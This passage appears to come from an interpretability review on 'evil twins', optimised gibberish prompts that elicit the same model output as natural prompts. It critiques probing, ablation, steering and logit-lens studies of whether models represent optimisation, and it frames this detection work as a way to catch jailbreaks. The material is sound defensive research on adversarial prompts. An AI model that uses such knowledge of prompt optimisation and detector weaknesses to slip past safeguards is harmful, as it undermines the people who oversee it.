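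If the probe labels the random strings and all other gibberish "optimised", it is detecting gibberish. The shuffled natural prompts would help show which cue it uses. They contain the same tokens as ordinary text, so if the probe labels them "optimised", it is responding to disorder. If it labels them "natural", it is probably responding to rare tokens.

The probe might instead pick out the twins and the failed searches but not the random strings. It would then be detecting a trace of the search algorithm, such as a tendency to choose tokens that strongly affect the model. This might help catch jailbreaks, but the signal would not depend on whether the search had worked.

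A probe that picks out only the successful twins would be the most interesting result, but it could still be adding together two ordinary signals. Suppose a prompt gets one point for being gibberish and one for leading to a coherent reply, and the probe's threshold is 1.5. Twins score 2, while natural prompts and failed searches score 1. The natural prompts with random tokens in front test this possibility. The researchers would keep only those whose output stays within the KL limit for twins, and match their lengths to the other groups. If the probe labels these prompts "optimised" as well, it is probably combining the two signals. A "natural" label would be good evidence that optimisation itself is linearly recoverable.

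Finally, the probe might fail to separate even natural prompts from twins when they have the same last token, the same length and similar token frequencies. Differences in those features would then explain most of its original success. A probe that fails on the other groups may have learned a shortcut and missed a better signal, as Devbunova's first probe did. The researchers should therefore train a new probe to separate twins from all the other groups. If that probe also performed at chance with plenty of training data, a linear probe of that size could not detect from those hidden states whether a prompt was optimised.

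## Does success with a few dimensions show a dedicated representation?

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and a probe could still identify the evil twins using only ten numbers from the hidden state. Whether this would show that the model has a small set of units for marking prompts as optimised depends partly on what the ten numbers are. Gurnee and colleagues and Kervadec and colleagues probed MLP neurons, while Melamed, McCabe and Huang probed coordinates of the hidden state. There is much less reason to expect one of those coordinates to mean anything by itself.

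### Why the choice of coordinates matters

The blocks of a model read the hidden state through matrices and write to it through matrices. One could therefore rotate every hidden state h with a rotation matrix R, and undo the rotation inside each matrix W that reads it:

W h = (W Rᵀ)(R h)

The matrices that write to the hidden state would need the same rotation. The rescaling step before each block doesn't prevent this, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length and one can fold the rest of the step into the neighbouring matrices. The rotated model would give the same output for every prompt, although nearly every number in its hidden states would differ.

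Rotating the inputs to MLP neurons and then rotating the outputs back can change what the layer computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. In a model like OPT, whose nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, two neurons with inputs 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first makes them 1.41 and 0, which the nonlinearity doesn't change, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Researchers call coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a *privileged basis*. A model can benefit from aligning its features with MLP neurons, because features that share a neuron can interfere with each other when they pass through its nonlinearity.

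A small example shows how rotation affects a sparse probe. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Natural prompts average (0, 0) and evil twins average (4, 0). A probe on the first coordinate alone is 98% accurate, and the second coordinate doesn't help distinguish them. After a 45-degree rotation, the twins average (2.83, 2.83). The best single coordinate now gives only 92%, and the probe needs both to reach 98% again. The feature now takes two coordinates instead of one, even though the model behaves identically.

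With 2,048 coordinates, the effect is much larger. This table shows the ideal accuracy when the whole gap of 4 lies on one coordinate, and after a random rotation has spread it over all of them:

| k | Gap on one coordinate | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 10 | 98% | 67% |
| 100 | 98% | 85% |
| 2,048 | 98% | 98% |

The theory by Saurez and colleagues explains why a property that the model reads out linearly should lie along some direction, or in some subspace, but not why that direction should coincide with a coordinate.

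Melamed, McCabe and Huang nevertheless report high accuracy with few coordinates. One possible explanation is that twins and natural prompts differ greatly. If the overall gap were 15 instead of 4, the best ten coordinates after a random rotation would give 95% accuracy, and even ten picked at random would give about 70%. In that case, the small k would be little evidence of how the model stores anything. The other possible explanation is that training has made some coordinates special, even though little in the architecture distinguishes them. Common training algorithms such as Adam scale the update to each weight separately, which could have this effect.

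A control used by Gurnee and colleagues could help separate these explanations. For 21 two-word phrases, they compared the best single neurons in a layer with the best single random weighted sums of that layer's neurons. The neurons were better predictors, which is evidence that the neuron basis is meaningful. The same control for evil twins would rotate the hidden states at random and repeat the ranking and the fit. If ten of the rotated coordinates did as well as the original ten, the original coordinates would not be special. Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not report such a control.

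### Outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found a few hidden-state coordinates whose weights are exceptionally large throughout the model, and showed that disabling them badly damages it. They found these *outlier dimensions* in six BERT-family models and four others, including GPT-2.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on BERT-base, which has two such dimensions among its 768. Removing both, by zeroing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing two random dimensions made no difference. They also ran Wikipedia text through the model and found that the size of the value in these dimensions correlates with how common the token at that position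 is in the training data. The correlation is strongest in the early layers for one dimension and in the middle layers for the other.

Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller models from scratch to test whether token frequency causes the outliers. In one model's training text, they replaced many common tokens with rare ones. Removing that model's most damaging outlier lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 points for the other two. They acknowledge that the altered text also made the model worse overall, which may explain part of the difference.

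BERT fills in blanks rather than continuing text, but Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied eight models of the kind used for evil twins, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median value across 50,000 passages was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer, ignoring signs. The models' last layers contained 4 to 38 outliers.

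In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 last-layer coordinates are outliers. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those 36 and zeroed the rest, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the". The outliers seem to give common tokens a constant boost, which the other coordinates outweigh when a rarer token fits the context. Five of the eight models behaved like this. The exceptions included OPT-13B, a larger relative of the models that Kervadec and colleagues probed.

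Puccetti and colleagues found that removing the outliers made BERT predict common tokens more often, whereas Macocco and colleagues found that it made most of the newer models predict them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the different models and definitions may explain this. Their finding also concerns the token the model is about to produce, while the main result of Puccetti and colleagues concerns the token it has just read.

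Either link could affect a probe for evil twins. A probe that reads an outlier dimension in an early or middle layer might detect rare tokens, and one that reads an outlier in the last layer might detect how strongly the model predicts a common next token. *Massive activations*, which Macocco and colleagues distinguish from their outliers, could be even more misleading. They can be 1,000 times the average size and appear only at certain positions or on certain tokens, such as punctuation marks. If one appeared on final full stops, a single coordinate could separate most natural prompts from twins that end in something else.

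Neither outlier study tested optimised prompts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not mention outlier dimensions or list the coordinates their probes used, so it is unknown whether the probes relied on outliers. Anyone with the hidden states could check this in minutes.

### Why the ranking favours large coordinates

Mean difference ignores how much each coordinate varies, and Melamed, McCabe and Huang don't mention putting the coordinates on a common scale first. Without that step, a coordinate can rank highly just because its values are large.

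An outlier coordinate may even outrank a useful one by chance. With 600 natural prompts and 600 twins, as in the earlier noise calculation, the measured gap for a useless outlier with a standard deviation of 50 would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. An ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a real gap of 2 would give 84% accuracy by itself, but it would rank below the useless outlier about half the time.

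Gurnee and colleagues found that accounting for spread made almost no difference when they ranked MLP neurons. Hidden-state coordinates may differ far more in scale, so this result may not apply to them.

If useless outliers had filled the top places in the ranking, the probes should have done badly at small k. Their reported success suggests that either the ranking mostly selected ordinary coordinates or the outliers it selected do differ between twins and natural prompts. The second possibility would fit well with the outliers' known links to token frequency and punctuation, and would make a dedicated representation of optimisation less likely. Repeating the ranking with standardised coordinates, and again without the outliers, would show how much the outliers contribute.

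### What a small set of units can mean

Even with MLP neurons, a probe that needs several units could be detecting either a property in superposition or a compound of simpler properties. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of superposition. In an early layer of Pythia-1B, three neurons respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word in other phrases. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, because few other phrases activate all three. Two-word phrases suit this arrangement well because only one can end at any given token.

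Their athlete neurons are an example of a compound. A probe for athletes could combine neurons for individual sports, none of which responds to athletes in general. A researcher can distinguish this from superposition by checking whether the neurons are active together, as they are in superposition. If the property is a union of narrower ones, each example tends to activate only one of the neurons. An evil-twin probe might similarly combine units for code fragments, foreign names and clusters of punctuation. If different twins activated different units, there would be little reason to say the model has a single representation of optimisation.

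This check doesn't work for a property that requires several others at once, such as being gibberish and also leading to a coherent reply, because the units for those properties would be active together, just as in superposition. A curve that rises slowly with k is even harder to interpret for hidden-state coordinates than for neurons, because a rotation alone can spread a single feature over many coordinates.

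Research on superposition also gives a reason to doubt that models have a dedicated unit for optimised prompts. In small models built to study superposition, the most common and important features get their own dimensions, while rarer ones share. French is common in training data, so a neuron for it is useful, but GCG output should almost never appear there. A unit for garbled text in general would be less surprising, since web pages contain plenty of it.

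A probe that succeeds with one unit can make a widespread signal look local, because other units carrying the same information would add little to its accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues note this weakness and suggest repeatedly removing the chosen neurons and training a new probe on the rest until accuracy drops. Without this step, the number of units in a sparse probe shows how many are enough for the classification, but not how many carry the information.

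### A good classifier can hide a poor ranking

High accuracy doesn't show that the ranking found the right units either, as Antverg and Belinkov found in an experiment on grammatical properties. Their "neurons" were hidden-state coordinates from a multilingual version of BERT. They used three rankings, including mean difference, and tried two classifiers on 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

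In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of coordinates. One classifier, which models each class as a bell curve, sometimes did better than the linear one even with badly ranked coordinates, but control tasks showed that it was also more prone to memorising individual words. In other cases it failed because the values did not follow a bell curve, and the linear classifier did better even with a bad ranking.

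When Antverg and Belinkov kept the classifier fixed, the best-ranked coordinates usually beat random ones. So the sensible way to judge a ranking is to change the coordinates and keep the classifier the same. Melamed, McCabe and Huang used only logistic regression classifiers, but their two probing baselines change the prompts rather than the coordinates. A third baseline with randomly chosen coordinates would show whether the ranking helped. Wang and colleagues found that random coordinates could detect grammatical errors better than chance, so they might do very well at detecting text as disordered as an evil twin.

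Antverg and Belinkov also compared the coordinates chosen for different languages. When they ranked coordinates by mean difference in one middle layer, 70 of the top 100 for singular versus plural were the same in Spanish and French. Two random sets of 100 out of 768 would share about 13. The same comparison would be useful for evil twins, whose natural prompts come from four datasets. If mostly the same coordinates ranked highest for Wikipedia sentences and Alpaca instructions, that would support a common representation, although a shared confound such as rare tokens could produce the same overlap.

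### Do sparse autoencoders help?

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions in the hidden state, so its features don't have to line up with the coordinates. In principle, randomly rotating the hidden state would make no difference to it. If a model represented optimisation along some direction, a sparse autoencoder might find that direction and express the representation as a single number.

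Kantamneni and colleagues' results are discouraging for this idea. Validation data favoured an autoencoder probe over five ordinary methods on only 14 of their 113 tasks, and autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks.

When Kantamneni and colleagues used each autoencoder feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, the autoencoders' win rate rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the autoencoders' win rate fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent benefit had come from using every token. This might also be a better way to detect evil twins, since most of their odd tokens come before the end.

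An autoencoder feature can also be narrower than it looks. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature that identified GCG's output perfectly might miss the output of another search algorithm.

The most relevant of their tasks was to separate text written by people from text written by ChatGPT. A single feature, which responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, reached an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so the probe had found a difference in the last token. A shortcut of this kind could explain the evil-twin results. The autoencoder feature made the shortcut easy to spot, but the researchers also found it with an ordinary logistic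 regression, by running the regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most.

Researchers generally train sparse autoencoders on ordinary text, so the learned features may poorly describe the hidden states of optimised gibberish prompts. If no feature identified evil twins, the reason could be the autoencoder's training data rather than the model.

### Circuits made of neurons

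Interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they thought individual neurons were too tangled to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They looked for *circuits*, small sets of a model's parts that together produce a particular behaviour. The behaviour they studied was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to select the parts of Llama 3.1 8B with the largest estimated effect on the choice of verb, then tested those parts on 40 new pairs.

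A good circuit has to pass two tests. The model should still prefer the right verb when the researchers fix everything outside the circuit at its average value, and it should lose that preference when they do the same to the circuit.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits built from MLP neurons with circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. The block adds this output to the hidden state, so the two share the same coordinates. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each part's effect reduced them further, until about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed roughly the same number of units. Like Gurnee and colleagues, Arora and colleagues think neurons do better than output coordinates because the nonlinearity makes neurons a privileged basis.

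The comparison shows that the number of units can depend strongly on the coordinates used to count them, although it involves circuits rather than probes, and subject–verb agreement is a simple behaviour. It also agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's probing results, in which single neurons did better than single transcoder features.

The available results for optimised prompts are hard to combine, because Kervadec and colleagues probed neurons without varying k, while Melamed, McCabe and Huang varied k but probed hidden-state coordinates. Running the latter procedure on the MLP neurons of the same 17 models would provide the missing results without new searches, because the evil twins already exist.

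## Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe's success shows only that the hidden states contain the information. The rest of the model may not use it, so Gurnee and colleagues also ablated their French neuron. Melamed, McCabe and Huang similarly ablated the coordinates that distinguish evil twins from natural prompts, and the result contradicted their hypothesis.

### Information that a network doesn't need

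In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small neural networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for grammatical properties such as the tense of the main verb. To test whether the networks encoded tense because the task required it, they made a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary examples.

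The probes did about equally well after both kinds of training. In one type of network, they identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. Across four types of network and three grammatical properties, the two accuracies always differed by less than three percentage points.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–64% and was again about the same after past-tense training as after ordinary training.

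They also tried an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings started with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect the "c" with well above chance accuracy even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with larger hidden states retained more of this information but did no better on the task.

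These networks were much simpler than the models used for evil twins. But a large language model has ample capacity to encode incidental information, and a probe for optimised prompts may be detecting some of it.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether BERT uses a property to predict words, by removing the property and measuring how much worse the predictions became. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden state, then removed the directions it used. They repeated both steps on what was left until no new classifier did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label.

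Removing many directions can damage the model regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They also supplied the correct labels again and retrained the word-prediction step to see whether this restored accuracy.

These are some of their results for BERT's last layer, where accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal:

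| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not significantly correlated with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions.

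BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a version of the test that hid the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase-boundary information from certain middle layers made its predictions somewhat worse, so the information in the last layer may be left over from earlier processing. Later layers could also partly reconstruct a property that the researchers had removed from an earlier one. An ablation at a single layer can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on the information.

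The removal method takes out too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with 45 fine-grained parts of speech. Removing them reduced word accuracy to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.9%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

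Mean projection gave a much clearer result. It removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average hidden state and the average of all the others. This reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%.

With only two classes, such as natural and optimised prompts, mean projection removes a single direction. The two classes then have the same average, so a linear probe has very little it can use to tell them apart.

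### Ablating the coordinates that identify twins

Melamed, McCabe and Huang used a simpler kind of removal. Changing tokens harms optimised prompts more than natural ones, so they hypothesised that optimised prompts would also be more sensitive to changes inside the model.

To test this, they took the coordinates that ranked highest for separating twins from natural prompts at a given layer, set them to zero, and ran the rest of the model as usual. They measured the effect by the overlap in the ten most likely next tokens, presumably comparing each prompt's predictions before and after the ablation. They describe measuring this "for each (original, optimized) prompt pair", but they discuss the effect on each type of prompt separately. They also ablated randomly chosen coordinates as a baseline.

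Ablating the top-ranked coordinates changed the predictions more than ablating random ones, for both natural and optimised prompts. But in most layers of each model, ablation affected the two types of prompt similarly, contrary to the hypothesis. In some models, ablating the first or last layer had a larger effect than ablating the others. The researchers published these results, like the probe results, only as plots.

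Their paper is not entirely consistent about whether ablating late layers affects optimised prompts more. In the section on the ablation, they report a larger effect in the first and last layers, but do not say that it was larger for optimised prompts. In a later section, they write that ablations in late layers "appear to have a stronger effect on optimized prompts", but the closing discussion again reports no significant difference between the two types. They give no figure for the difference in late layers, so the remark in the later section is weak evidence that optimised prompts depend more on those layers.

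Large effects in the first and last layers wouldn't be surprising for any input. Every later layer builds on the output of the first, and no later layer can compensate for damage to the last.

### Why similar damage is hard to interpret

Zero may be a very unusual value for a coordinate. Suppose a coordinate averages 30 on natural prompts and 33 on twins, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A probe could use it to separate the groups with 93% accuracy. Setting it to zero shifts it by about 30 on natural prompts and 33 on twins, so nearly all of the change is the same for both. The damage would probably be similar for both groups, whether or not any later layer responds to the difference of 3. Setting the coordinate to 31.5 on every prompt would also remove the difference, but would shift the average in each group by only 1.5.

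This could also explain why zeroing the top-ranked coordinates did more damage than zeroing random ones. The ranking favours coordinates with large values, including outlier dimensions, and zeroing those can harm a model's predictions on ordinary text too. Randomly chosen coordinates would mostly have smaller values. A better baseline would be coordinates with similarly large values that don't distinguish twins from natural prompts.

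Even if size had no effect, equal damage would show only that the coordinates matter for both types of prompt. They might encode something the model always needs, such as the identity of the last token, and also happen to differ between twins.

The result is evidence against a simple version of the strongest claim, in which optimised prompts work through a few coordinates that natural prompts hardly use. If the ablation had removed such coordinates, it should have disrupted the twins and left the natural prompts mostly intact. The result is weaker evidence against a mechanism that is spread over many coordinates or that the ranking missed. If the researchers applied their published formula literally, without an absolute value, they never ablated the coordinates that are higher on twins.

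The overlap measure is also crude. If the probability of the most likely token fell from 0.9 to 0.3 but the top ten tokens stayed the same, the overlap would be perfect. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, the others in the top ten have tiny probabilities and could easily drop out without any real change in behaviour. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after the ablation would avoid both problems.

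### More informative interventions

Mean ablation replaces a value with its average instead of zero. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, applied it to a direction that separates two languages in the hidden state. If v is a direction of length 1 and μ is the average hidden state, the new state is

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

The dot product measures how far the state is from the average along v, and the formula subtracts that amount. For evil twins, v could be the direction of the mean difference, with μ averaged over equal numbers of natural prompts and twins. Every prompt would then have the average value along v, and the rest of its hidden state would not change. Researchers could compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

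Mean ablation only removes information. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes this from changing what the hidden state encodes. Evil twins are well suited to the second approach because each has a natural partner. Researchers could give the twin its partner's value along v:

h′(twin) = h(twin) + ((h(natural) − h(twin)) · v) v

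They could do this at the last token, since the earlier tokens of the two prompts don't correspond to each other, and then measure the KL divergence from the natural prompt's output. Different results would support different explanations:

| Effect on the twin's output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost no change | Later layers make little use of the difference at that position |
| Closer to the natural prompt's output | The probe detects part of what makes the twin an imperfect imitation |
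| Further from the natural prompt's output | The twin depends on its unusual value |

The last result would be the most interesting, especially if giving natural prompts their twins' values did little harm. That would be evidence of a role specific to optimised prompts. The zero ablation gave no such evidence.

A third option is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state and observing how the output changes. This works very well for language. Qwen 3.5-2B produced almost no Chinese until Srivastav steered it towards Chinese at one layer, after which 99.4% of the characters in its output were Chinese. Adding a random vector of the same length gave only 2.7%. So a property that a probe can read may well be one that the model uses.

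A steering test is harder to design for prompt type, because there is no obvious equivalent of counting Chinese characters. Researchers would first need to find a consistent difference between the model's outputs after twins and after natural prompts. For instance, the probabilities for the first token of the reply might be more spread out after a twin. They could then test whether steering natural prompts towards the twins produces the same difference.

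If steering along the probe's weights had no effect, this would not be strong evidence that the model ignores prompt type. In the earlier example, the noise in neurons A and B had a correlation of 0.9. The best probe uses B only to cancel the noise in A, so its weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9. Steering along those weights would lower B almost as much as it raised A, even though B has the same average in both classes. Steering along the mean difference would change only A.

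Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar conflict in three language models. They adjusted the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% as much effect on the model's answers as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference.

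*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions that strongly influence the model. This made them much better for steering, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so ordinary probes seem to get some of their accuracy from directions that barely affect the output. But choosing a different direction does not always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports small experiments with seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers more accurate, including the probe's weights and the mean difference. All seven changed the output, but none in the intended way.

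Sparsity is another disadvantage for steering, because the probe's weights cover perhaps ten coordinates while the difference between twins and natural prompts may span thousands. Steering along the full mean difference would therefore be a better first test.

### System prompts

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, describe a probe that is highly accurate although the hidden states seem to change very little. They gave 17 instruction-tuned models 100 ordinary queries under 20 system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The prompts included safety instructions, personas such as a Shakespearean actor, and minimal prompts such as "You are an AI."

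Usama and Chang measured change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the hidden states of the same tokens with and without a system prompt. CKA equals 1 if the hidden states keep the same pattern of similarities to one another, even if all of them have moved. They counted a layer as changed if CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers on average, safety prompts 7.3% and minimal prompts 4.9%.

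For the same 14 models, they trained linear probes to identify which of five categories a system prompt belonged to. Average accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance, and it was at least 85% at every layer. They concluded that safety instructions in the prompt are "seen" but not deeply "acted upon".

The probe may partly be recognising particular prompts. The 1,900 examples came from only 19 fixed system prompts, each combined with 100 queries, and Usama and Chang do not report holding out whole prompts. The probe could therefore have learned how each prompt affects the hidden state without learning anything common to its category. Kervadec and colleagues avoided a similar problem by testing on new tasks.

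CKA is also a poor measure of whether a model uses information. It subtracts the average hidden state before comparing, so adding the same vector to every token's hidden state leaves CKA at exactly 1. A probe could easily detect that vector, and steering shows that adding a vector can greatly change the output. If every evil twin's hidden state were its partner's plus one fixed vector, CKA would still be 1 at that layer, even if the vector strongly affected later layers.

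Other kinds of small changes also have little effect on CKA. Usama and Chang prove an upper bound on the fall in CKA that is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so halving a small change cuts the bound to about a quarter.

The choice of queries is another reason for caution. They covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, whereas several of the safety prompts concern harmful or illegal requests. Following those prompts perfectly would require little change in how a model processes an ordinary question.

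Usama and Chang replaced the hidden states at the five most changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt, and did the same for the five least changed layers. Replacing the most changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models, but they measured the effect on how much of the reply to a programming question looked like code. To test whether the models act on safety instructions, they could make the same replacements on requests that the instructions forbid and count how often the models still refuse.

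## How do optimised prompts produce the same output as natural ones?

An optimised prompt, or "evil twin", consists of different tokens from its natural prompt but leads the model to similar predictions. Researchers have looked for the layers where the model's representations of the two prompts converge, and for the tokens responsible for the twin's effect. The results suggest, though not conclusively, that the model processes the twin as it would any other unusual input, rather than through a separate pathway.

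### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The usual tool for finding where predictions converge is the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally makes its prediction after the last layer. It rescales the hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix U to get a score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The logit lens applies the same steps to the hidden state h(ℓ) after an earlier layer ℓ:

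prediction at layer ℓ = softmax( U · rescale(h(ℓ)) )

Each layer adds something to the hidden state, so this is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens can give meaningless results in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token at that position. The lens is also biased towards some tokens over others. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's real averages by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, whereas the averages for Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

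Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the *tuned lens*, first applies a linear map and an offset to the hidden state. They fit both separately for each layer, so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the readings much more accurate as predictions, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a lens trained to resemble the final output may hide the steps that led to it.

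Even with the tuned lens, early readings contain little about the particular prompt. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% after the last layer. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early guesses. Two unrelated prompts could therefore give similar early readings just because attention has not yet added much context.

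### Similar, different, then similar again

Melamed, McCabe and Huang applied the logit lens to the last token of both prompts in each evil-twin pair and calculated the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every layer. In the instruction-tuned models, the distributions start out similar, gradually diverge in the middle layers, and become similar again in the last few. In the base models, they tend to differ from the early layers onwards but converge sharply near the end. The researchers conclude that the later layers are mainly responsible for the convergence.

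The early part of this pattern is the least reliable because a shared chat template could explain it, especially if the lens mostly returns the last input token.

The convergence at the end is partly a product of the search. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction, so the KL divergence there is that of the reply's first token. The divergence over a whole continuation is a sum with one term per token:

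KL(whole continuation) = KL(first token) + average KL(second token, given the first) + …

No term can be negative, so the first term cannot exceed the total. The search minimises an estimate of that total, and the researchers discarded every twin that finished above 10 nats, so a pair whose predictions stayed very far apart would rarely have reached the analysis. Because the two prompts also contain different tokens, almost any mechanism would produce a difference somewhere in the model that shrinks by the end.

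The search does not determine how late or how suddenly the convergence happens, so the timing could be informative. But Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the hidden states often change sharply at the final layer, so the logit lens may give misleading results for the layers just before it. Pairs of natural prompts with equally similar outputs, such as close paraphrases, would be a useful comparison. If they also converged only in the last few layers, optimisation would not explain the pattern. Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not report this comparison.

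Without relying on a lens, Gupta and colleagues took Pythia-6.9B's hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the swap was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late layer. Researchers could insert the hidden states of an optimised prompt and its natural partner separately into an unrelated prompt, and compare the layers at which each begins to control the output.

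### Why a probe can succeed where the readings agree

Sparse probes could identify twins even in layers where the logit lens gives similar readings for both prompts. This is possible because a probe only needs a consistent difference, even if it is small. Suppose that at some layer the lens gives "the" a probability of 50% after every natural prompt and 52% after every twin, and gives "a" the rest. The KL divergence between the two distributions is only 0.0008 nats, but a threshold at 51% would classify every prompt correctly.

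The rescaling step can also hide differences. Suppose a hidden state has 2,048 coordinates, all of typical size 1 except for an outlier of 300 that is the same in both prompts. Rescaling divides every coordinate by about 6.7, compared with about 1 if there were no outlier. Small differences affect the KL divergence roughly in proportion to their square, so the outlier could reduce the divergence between the two readings by a factor of about 45. A probe applied to the hidden state before rescaling would be unaffected.

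The average KL divergence could also be large with no consistent difference for a probe to learn, if each optimised prompt differed from its natural twin in its own way.

### Deleting and replacing tokens

The layer-by-layer results show little about which parts of a twin matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested this by changing the twins and checking whether the model still produced the same continuation. Their 208 twins for Pythia-6.9B are ten tokens long, and the corresponding natural prompts are Wikipedia fragments averaging 39 tokens. They excluded fragments that the model continued much as Wikipedia does, because it might have memorised those passages.

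One natural prompt is `Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote, "`, which the model continues "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Its optimised twin contains "pulls", "Ryan", "184" and "critics", and also ends in an opening quotation mark.

The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. Most twins could lose at least one token, and those lost 2.6 on average. In the film example, "184" could be deleted but "critics" could not. Some tokens are probably there only because the search has to fill ten positions. The last token could almost never be deleted.

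Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried each of the 10,000 most common tokens in Pythia's training text at every position in the shortened twins. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average number of substitutes was 303, but the median was only 15, so a minority of tokens had a great many. The paper calls tokens with many substitutes *fillers*, because the position must be occupied but the choice of token hardly matters. Tokens with few substitutes are *keywords*, and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Replacing the last token almost always changed the continuation.

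Some substitutions changed the continuation sensibly. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one twin changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". In another, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" changed a phrase about a mushroom's colour to one about a face's colour. This suggests that the model combines the meanings of a twin's parts to some extent, instead of responding only to the exact string.

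The wider evidence for this is modest. About 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the researchers compared word vectors and found that the substitute token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

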